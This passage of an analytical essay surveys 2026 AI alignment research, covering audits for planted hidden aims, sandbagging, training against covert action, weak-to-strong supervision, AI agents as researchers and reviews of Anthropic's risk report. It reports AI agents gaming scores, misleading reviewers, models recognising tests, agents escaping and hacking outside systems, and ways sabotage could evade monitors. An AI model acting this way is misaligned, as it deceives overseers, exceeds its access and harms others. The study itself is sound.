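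The next increase in funding may depend on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the possible new money at $40 billion a year and said it depends on two companies going public. Resolution likewise hopes for donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. At $40 billion a year, philanthropists could outspend Apollo. But a fall in the value of AI companies would also shrink the safety budget, and organisations that expect to be funded by those shares would have a financial reason not to call for slower AI development.

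## Laboratory experiments on alignment problems with a measurable goal

Small laboratory experiments give quicker results than the alignment programmes. Researchers build a small problem whose answer they already know, such as finding a hidden goal that they gave a model, and count how often a method solves it. They have done this for auditing, reliable training, interpretability and scalable oversight. The results bear on three of the five conditions for a mission programme: an agreed measure of success, an existing technical core and quick tests. They do not establish whether the methods would work as well in real use.

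### Finding a planted aim

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which one group trained a model to pursue a secret aim and four other teams tried to discover it. The trainers first gave the model invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One such quirk was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The trainers then taught the model to exploit some of the quirks and not to admit it. The model also exploited quirks it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

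Three of the four teams found the aim. They could study the model's internal activity and search its training data, where the invented documents were a strong clue. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the aim.

Expert teams are slow and expensive, so Anthropic later gave the same game to AI agents. A single agent found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026) turned the game into a standard test with 56 models. The test covers 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Each behaviour was planted in two ways, with two levels of training not to confess it (14 × 2 × 2). An AI investigator questions each model over several turns and then names the behaviour it suspects. Researchers can change the investigator's tools to measure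 how much each one helps.

The investigator did better on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents than on models that had learned it from examples. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how researchers planted the aim. Nobody knows whether either method resembles the way aims arise by accident.

A test in which every model has been trained to misbehave also cannot reveal false alarms. AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) included normal models as well. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability. A second team could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging. Some imitated a weaker model so well that questioning did not expose them. Retraining a sandbagging model on a single correct example restored its full ability, but the same retraining sometimes improved normal models too.

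False alarms matter most when hidden aims are rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and an audit flags 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag 9 models with a hidden aim and 99 without one, so a developer will usually be right to doubt a warning.

Even so, auditing comes close to meeting all three conditions. Researchers agree on what counts as winning these games, AI investigators can play them repeatedly, and an investigator with interchangeable tools gives other people a technical core to improve. A mission could make the test harder by paying one group to plant aims using secret methods, including some models without planted aims, and publishing both the correct detections and the false alarms.

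### Training models not to act covertly

Once an auditor finds a bad aim, someone has to remove it. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions. These include secretly breaking a rule, hiding relevant information from the user and deliberately failing a test. The researchers wrote a short specification that forbade such actions and required the model to report any conflict between its rules to a person. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the specification before acting.

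The researchers tested both models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. In one, the model learns that it may not be released if it does too well in chemistry, and then has to answer chemistry questions. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold for both models, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

Some of this improvement may not be real. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that the situation looked like a test, and did so more often after the training. To see whether this mattered, the researchers altered the reasoning. Models acted covertly less often when it described the situation as a test, and more often when it did not. The training may therefore have taught the models both to follow the specification and to recognise tests, and the researchers could not say how much each contributed to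 the improvement. If models behave better because they recognise a test, its results are a much less useful guide to how they behave elsewhere.

In a later study of more kinds of failure, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Each method was used to train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests of the behaviour and rejected it if its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions had clearly got worse.

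The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model scores 0.6 on a test where 1 is perfect, and training raises that to 0.9, the method has closed 0.3 of the 0.4 gap, or 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 10 per cent on a third gives an ordinary average of 57 per cent but a geometric mean of 40 per cent. A method that produces no improvement on one test scores zero overall, like a technology that fails one of the rules in Almudi and colleagues' version.

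| Failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in a cleverly disguised form | 67% |
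| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
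| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

These figures are for the tests the agents were trying to do better on. The leading method also beat the untrained model in all ten cases on another test of each failure, which the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model creates awkward situations for another over several turns.

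Reliable training has the strongest technical core of the four subproblems, because every major developer already trains models on examples and scores, and researchers can test a change within an hour. Its measure is weaker, because the tests cover only failures that somebody has already named, and a model may recognise them as tests. In experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more aware of being tested. This rule is sensible as long as researchers can measure that awareness. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, which is Hubinger's main worry.

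### Interpretability and the argument over its measure

If researchers could read a model's aims from its internal activity, it would matter less whether the model recognised a test. They can already identify and change one small part of that activity. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that in many chat models a single direction in the numbers that make up this activity largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Models stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers erased the direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it.

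Chen and colleagues' agents used this discovery to defend against jailbreaks. They combined ordinary safety training with edits to the refusal direction, and their best method closed 67 per cent of the gap. This is a practical success for interpretability, although the figure does not separate the effect of the edits from that of the training.

Interpretability has done less well against simpler methods. In *AuditBench*, tools that look inside the model sometimes helped the investigator, but the investigator did best with tools that only ask the model questions, especially those that use other AI models to write a wide variety of prompts. The experiment also found a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool can produce accurate clues without helping the investigator that uses it. For example, a tool might correctly link a model's activity to loyalty, foreign policy, cooking and the weather, but the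 investigator might spend the whole session asking about cooking and get nowhere. The success of three human teams in the 2025 game does not settle whether interpretability beats simpler methods either, because those teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model.

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to judge their field by contests of this kind. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda tested how well sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Sparse autoencoders split a model's activity into thousands of features that people can try to label. A much simpler statistical probe did better, and the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. That December the team argued that interpretability researchers should choose practical problems and measure their progress on them.

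Others still want to understand models completely. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI have trained small models with most of their internal connections set to zero, which makes it easier to trace how they do a task. They test an explanation by switching off every part of the model that it leaves out and checking whether the model can still do the task. This test measures progress quickly, but the approach has worked best on small models built for the purpose. OpenAI also scored its earlier explanations of GPT-2's neurons, and hardly any scored high.

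A mission programme would do better with the practical measure. An auditor, a developer and a regulator can all see whether a tool helped to catch a planted aim, but they may not agree that an explanation is complete. But simpler methods may win most contests for years, and a director under pressure would then cut the research most likely to help with a model that behaves well in every test. Simple probes and edits are a technical core that researchers can improve now. Complete explanation has no such core yet, so it belongs in the kind of open-ended search that Sarewitz and Nelson recommend.

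### Weak supervisors and strong students

Scalable oversight seems impossible to test, because an experiment would need an AI whose work people cannot judge. OpenAI's Superalignment team found a way round this in December 2023 by putting a weak model in the place of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure that later researchers have adopted:

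1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have done with a perfect teacher.

The result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

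Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student trained on its answers gets 72 per cent, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. The student has gained 12 points out of a possible 20, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

A strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can outperform the weaker model because it learned a great deal before that training. The weaker model's answers mainly show it which task to do. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as good as GPT-2. On language tasks, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weaker model and GPT-4 trained on correct answers. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when they also rewarded it for giving confident answers, even when they differed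 from the weaker model's. It recovered much less of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

PGR can be misleading when the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that a new method raised PGR from 7 to 120 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, while the student's actual score rose from 75.2 to 81.5 per cent. These figures imply that the supervisor scored about 74.8 per cent and the ceiling was about 80.4 per cent, a gap of less than 6 points. A PGR above 100 per cent also shows that the "ceiling" is only the score of one training method, which a better method can exceed.

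The highest result on the harder task of predicting people's preferences came from AI agents at Anthropic in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak model with half a billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, while another good one worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the score improved by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspected they had not drawn out the large model's own judgement well enough, so the method may still work at that scale.

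Debate is another way for a weak judge to supervise strong models. Two models argue for opposite answers, in the hope that a false claim will be hard to defend against an equally able opponent. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent without one. For AI judges the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks that year. It helped most when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. Results were mixed when the judge instead knew less or reasoned less well than the debaters, which is more like supervising a superintelligence.

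In 2025 Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured how well an overseer can supervise a model stronger than itself. They rated models with Elo, the chess system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. When the overseer was 400 points behind, it succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in a debate game, but only about 10 per cent of the time in a game that involved finding a flaw hidden in computer code. These experiments began to measure how quickly supervision fails as the gap between two generations of models grows, which Hubinger and his critics disagreed about.

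PGR is attractive for a mission because anyone can calculate it, a training run in Wen and colleagues' set-up takes less than two hours, and researchers already have several standard methods to improve on. But calculating it requires the correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to mark the student, and people supervising a model that knows more than they do don't have those answers. Even if researchers pushed PGR close to 1 on every known task, they would still have to argue by analogy that the method works where nobody can check. Human mistakes may also differ from a small model's mistakes, and a very capable student might learn to predict its supervisors' errors instead of the truth.

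### AI agents as alignment researchers

The April trial also suggested a way round the shortage of researchers. Myers found that moving biologists to a new subject takes a lot of money, whereas AI agents can simply be assigned to one. The trial used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each working on its own to propose ideas, run experiments and post results to a shared forum. The agents did better when each started with a different vague direction, because otherwise they soon converged on the same few ideas. Giving them a fixed series of steps to follow made their results worse.

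The agents worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. At that price, $1 billion, about what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, would buy 45 million hours. That is about 25,000 person-years at 1,800 hours a year, close to the highest estimate of all alignment research done since 2001. An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's, and experiments on large models would cost much more, but a mission working on problems like this one would no longer be short of staff.

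Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with a larger group of people, 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each researcher was given up to eight hours to devise a method for one of the ten failures. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

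Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better. A fairer contest would give people the same computers and let them keep trying, though they would make far fewer attempts in 48 hours.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap on an audit of the ten failures, using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. This resembles the chain of supervisors that Hubinger's optimistic critic described, in which each model helps to align the next. However, the experiment tested only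 one link in such a chain, between models of similar ability, and only on ten failures that people had already defined.

The agents also cheated. In Wen and colleagues' trial, agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked but couldn't see the correct ones. Some worked out which answer was right by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. When the task was to judge whether a piece of code was correct, agents ran the code and ignored the weak supervisor. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Chen and colleagues had other models check the agents' code and records, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

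### Routine tasks and original research

AI companies now use agents for much of their ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents finished such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Research task at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
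| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by task, and from August to mid-October agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise may not be due to ability alone. In September OpenAI had announced that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

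Newer models also speed up the people who use them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, which is 1.8 times as fast. Participants could check whether a change had helped by timing the program, and most tasks on which agents do well have a similar measure of progress.

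Agents have done worse when they had to find a new idea and judge its value. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as a recently published one they had not seen. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's achieved at most 35 per cent of the published method's gain, or 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied it from older work. Both models repeated almost identical runs until chance produced a better score, and gave little or no warning of this in their reports. Newer models that probably had seen the published method scored higher but still did not match it, so carrying out an idea was also difficult.

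Epoch AI, which ran that experiment, has also tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65 per cent of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Someone who didn't read the report closely might miss this mistake, but a careful human researcher would probably have noticed it.

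In November 2026, Hong found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI ability, met the employee standard on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in an agent that has to judge other agents' research.

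### What mathematics has that alignment lacks

The same generation of models has done far better in mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch AI's index, compared with 164 for software engineering. AI systems have also settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. This may be partly because the models have more aptitude for mathematics, but the way researchers check the work probably matters more.

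Failed attempts at a proof do no harm, because software can check each one and reject it. In experiments with noisy scores, however, extra attempts can create false successes. Suppose useless training methods score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point due to chance. If an agent tries 150 of them, the best will score between 52 and 53 by luck. An agent that runs thousands of experiments will get some impressive scores even if none of its methods work.

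Alignment researchers can catch lucky results and many kinds of cheating by choosing the winner on one test and measuring it on another that the agents have never seen, as Chen and colleagues did. This does not help if both tests miss the same failure, or if the model recognises both as tests. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argued in 2026 that automated research is most dangerous on problems that people find hard to judge, because mistakes can pass unnoticed into the methods that developers rely on.

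A mission could already give AI agents much of the work on auditing, reliable training and weak-to-strong supervision, wherever a score measures their progress. Its human researchers would then spend more of their time designing the scores. Wen and colleagues expect this design work to become the main bottleneck, and it proved difficult in their own trial. They put substantial effort into making their tests resistant to cheating, but the agents found so many shortcuts in the mathematics and programming tests that only the chat test was fit for the main experiment.

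## Whether laboratory results hold for deployed AI systems

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs evidence that a method's success in tests means the system is safe to use. This evidence is called assurance. Nelson's requirement that laboratory results hold in practice is unusually hard to meet for AI systems. A wind tunnel works because air flows over a wing the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

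Assurance would be difficult even without that problem. The bank has a thousand clean test runs from its model, but a model that failed on 3 runs in 1,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all (0.997 to the power of 1,000). The clean record is therefore good evidence only against failure rates above 3 in 1,000, and a model with that failure rate, run once a night, would fail about once a year. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real nights at the bank and that next year's model will behave like this year's.

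### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public attempt at assurance for leading models is Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the company's models as of 15 July. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The company's previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The assessment centres on Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger model that Anthropic uses only internally. It considers eight routes to catastrophe, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, corrupting its successor's training data, or copying itself to outside computers.

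Anthropic divides the risk into three parts. The first is misalignment it already knows about. The second is unknown misalignment that affects a model in most situations, and the third is unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each part, it considers this product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards would miss

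Applying laboratory results to deployed systems depends heavily on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they were doing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably true for now but objected to how Anthropic treated the risk of undetected misalignment that affects most of what a model does. If a model has such misalignment, the safeguards have probably failed already.

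Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 per cent chance of such misalignment and that safeguards usually miss 10 per cent of the harm. The expected harm would then be 0.1 per cent of the possible harm. But a misaligned model that has passed every test is probably good at avoiding detection, so the safeguards might miss 90 per cent of the harm it does, which would make the expected harm nine times as large.

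METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions.

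The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would expect.

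Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is their most serious criticism, because finding no higher risk is reassuring only if the methods could have found one. Anthropic may have reached the right answer in July using a method that would have given the same answer if the risk had been higher.

METR had already relied partly on limited model capabilities in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that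 the model could not do the work.

That argument gets weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Without a way to measure a model's capabilities, nobody can safely argue that it is too weak to be dangerous.

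Outsiders also have trouble checking the reviewers. Anthropic gave METR much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But to avoid helping rival developers, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other scientists might have read it differently. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to check and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. She wants investigators to publish as much raw evidence as they can.

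### What testing missed in 2026

The year's best-known failures happened while companies were training or testing their models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes of AI agents within OpenAI to May. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes other agents that communicated through an old wiki when they were not supposed to, and some that attacked a public software repository. *X-Risk Weekly* (X-Risk Daily, 2026) reports that the hacking surprised OpenAI's officials.

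Anthropic then searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. All four occurred in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

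| Anthropic's search | Transcripts | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| First search, of tests where Claude could have had internet access | About 141,000 | 3 |
| Further tests that the first search had missed | Not stated | 1 |
| Wider search of tests, training and other logs | About 481 million | The same 4, and no others as serious |

The first search found about one incident per 47,000 transcripts. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the models were doing hacking exercises without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. But the incidents show that a developer can lose track of what its models are connected to, which no test score would reveal.

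Evidence from more ordinary work is patchier. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the agents they used internally, including the agents' unedited written reasoning. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of the results, reports that agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more, and that about 25 of 44 recorded incidents involved deception. The first figure means a developer should discount an agent's success rate on long tasks by about a sixth. The second describes the recorded incidents but doesn't measure how often incidents happen.

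Released models have had problems too. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's filters against help with chemical and biological weapons also had a gap for eleven months before the company realised. None of these figures shows how often models seriously misbehave in everyday use, which is what a bank would most like to know.

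### Models that recognise a test

During a test by Britain's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised they were being tested, as OpenAI's models sometimes did in the experiments with Apollo Research.

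A model may get the same passing score because it has no dangerous hidden aim or because it has one and recognises the test. Suppose 2 per cent of models have a dangerous hidden aim, and every other model passes. If a model with a hidden aim passes half the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model has such an aim from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. If such models usually recognise the test and pass 95 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 1.9 per cent, so the developer learns almost nothing from the same result.

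Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its assessment. thezvi replies that dangerous models are the most likely to take advantage of recognising a test. That seems right, and it means an average rate of test recognition, measured mostly on harmless models, would understate the problem.

Anthropic's four hacking incidents involved the opposite mistake, with Claude attacking real systems after people had told it the systems were simulated. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by making models suspect that everything is a test, since a model that believes this may be careless with real people's property.

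Records of real work are better evidence than laboratory tests, because a model doing a real job has no test to detect. Developers already search these records for misbehaviour. However, a model might still detect that someone will read the record, and there are far too many records for people to read them all.

### Whether each model can check the next

Optimists think AI can do most of this reading. In the discussion of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an optimistic critic of Hubinger gave two reasons to expect that each model can supervise the next. First, the successor is weaker than its supervisor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and check that they last. Second, the supervisor can read the successor's written reasoning and use probes of its internal activity. Such probes have detected deception in models that researchers had trained to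 deceive.

The failures of 2026 give this view some support. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that people discovered the rogue agents while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. They think known methods of restricting and monitoring agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that extra money would do more good if spent on those methods than on alignment research. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

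But developers can learn only from failures they notice. Agents that are bad at hiding get caught, so known incidents are little evidence about agents that are good at it. The sabotage of safety research that Hubinger feared could be as simple as reversing the results of a few experiments, which would take very little reasoning and leave no obvious damage to investigate. Another reader replied that a model can do much less sabotage if none of it can appear in the model's written reasoning. This is probably true at present, but it depends on models being bad at unwritten reasoning, as does Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities. Both arguments will weaken if models get better at it.

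Anthropic's wider search shows how soon people come to depend on AI checkers. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts picked out by an initial scan, which would take one person more than 400 years of full-time work at five minutes each. Claude found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a checker that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time.

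Developers could test a checker better by planting several hundred invented incidents in the records and counting how many it finds. This would let people verify the checker without repeating its work. The test stops working once models can misbehave in ways that people would not think to plant, or would not recognise if the checker pointed them out. It also cannot rule out that a checker overlooks real misbehaviour because it has the same fault itself, which is a particular danger when one Claude model checks another.

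### What aviation and nuclear power learn from use

Like AI developers, aircraft makers cannot prove safety by testing alone. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 300,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead combine evidence about the parts. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, multiplying their failure rates shows that both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. An AI developer can't do the same with two copies of a model, because both are likely to fail on the same input.

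Engineers then correct their mistakes using experience from service. The Boeing 737 MAX passed certification in 2017, but two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software reacting to a faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators recovered the flight recorders, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and Boeing changed the software.

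An American government study in 1975 estimated that a nuclear reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. At least five power reactors have melted down since then, in roughly 20,000 combined years of operation worldwide. The study covered only two American designs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people should not rely on calculations alone.

Near misses are a less harmful way to learn, provided that someone passes on the lesson. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Operators at Three Mile Island did not hear about the mistake. They made it themselves 18 months later, and the core partly melted. American nuclear companies then founded an institute to share such experience. Anthropic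 took about seven months to find its January 2026 incident, which suggests that AI developers still have to learn to notice their near misses.

| Experience | Can AI developers gather it safely? |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent errors in everyday work | Yes. Logs can record every step, and developers can replay the same situation thousands of times |
| Harmful actions that a safeguard blocked | Yes, if the monitoring notices them |
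| What a model does when it has real power and thinks nobody is watching | Only partly. A staged opportunity may look like a test, and a real one is dangerous |
| Subtle sabotage of safety research | Only if someone can check the research independently |
| A catastrophe that nobody can reverse | No |

Experience with AI systems also goes out of date much faster than experience with aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so each safe year is evidence about the next. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a good record for one model is only indirect evidence about its successor.

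A sensible compromise is to start each new model on work where mistakes do little harm and give it more freedom as it builds a good record. The bank could let its model change test software first, then minor live systems, and payments last. This would catch most ordinary faults, but not a model that behaves well until it controls something worth misusing.

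## Surveys and experiments on which values AI should follow

Testing cannot show whom a bank's AI model should tell if it finds that the bank has overcharged elderly customers. Researchers can measure how much people disagree about such questions, but it is less clear whether research can reduce the disagreement or only describe it.

### Early surveys on cars and chatbots

The largest survey, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), asked website visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot save everyone. Millions of people in 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions. Most preferred to save people rather than animals, larger groups rather than smaller ones, and the young rather than the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in one cluster of mostly Asian countries. MIT News reports that among the roughly 492,000 people who gave demographic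 details, answers did not differ markedly by age, education, income, politics or religion, but differed more by culture and geography. The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries.

In a follow-up, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. In every country, people were more willing to divert a runaway trolley towards someone than to push someone in front of it, but the strength of this preference varied between countries.

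For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models in late 2023 about subjects of their own choice, including controversial ones. Beforehand, the participants rated the importance of various qualities in a model from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, with answers spread widely above and below that.

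No single model was most people's first choice. American participants would choose the most popular model about 45 per cent of the time if they saw its answer beside answers from three others, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Those who chose a different answer may still have liked the most popular model's. When Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 white Americans pick the model instead of representative groups, the population as a whole did slightly better on average, but non-white participants did worse.

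### Where people agree and where they divide

The PRISM participants also wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted these instructions by the values they expressed. The table shows how many people out of 1,500 asked for each kind of behaviour, had mixed feelings about it or asked for the opposite.

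| Behaviour | Wanted it | Mixed | Wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping people safe from harm | 319 | 10 | 0 |
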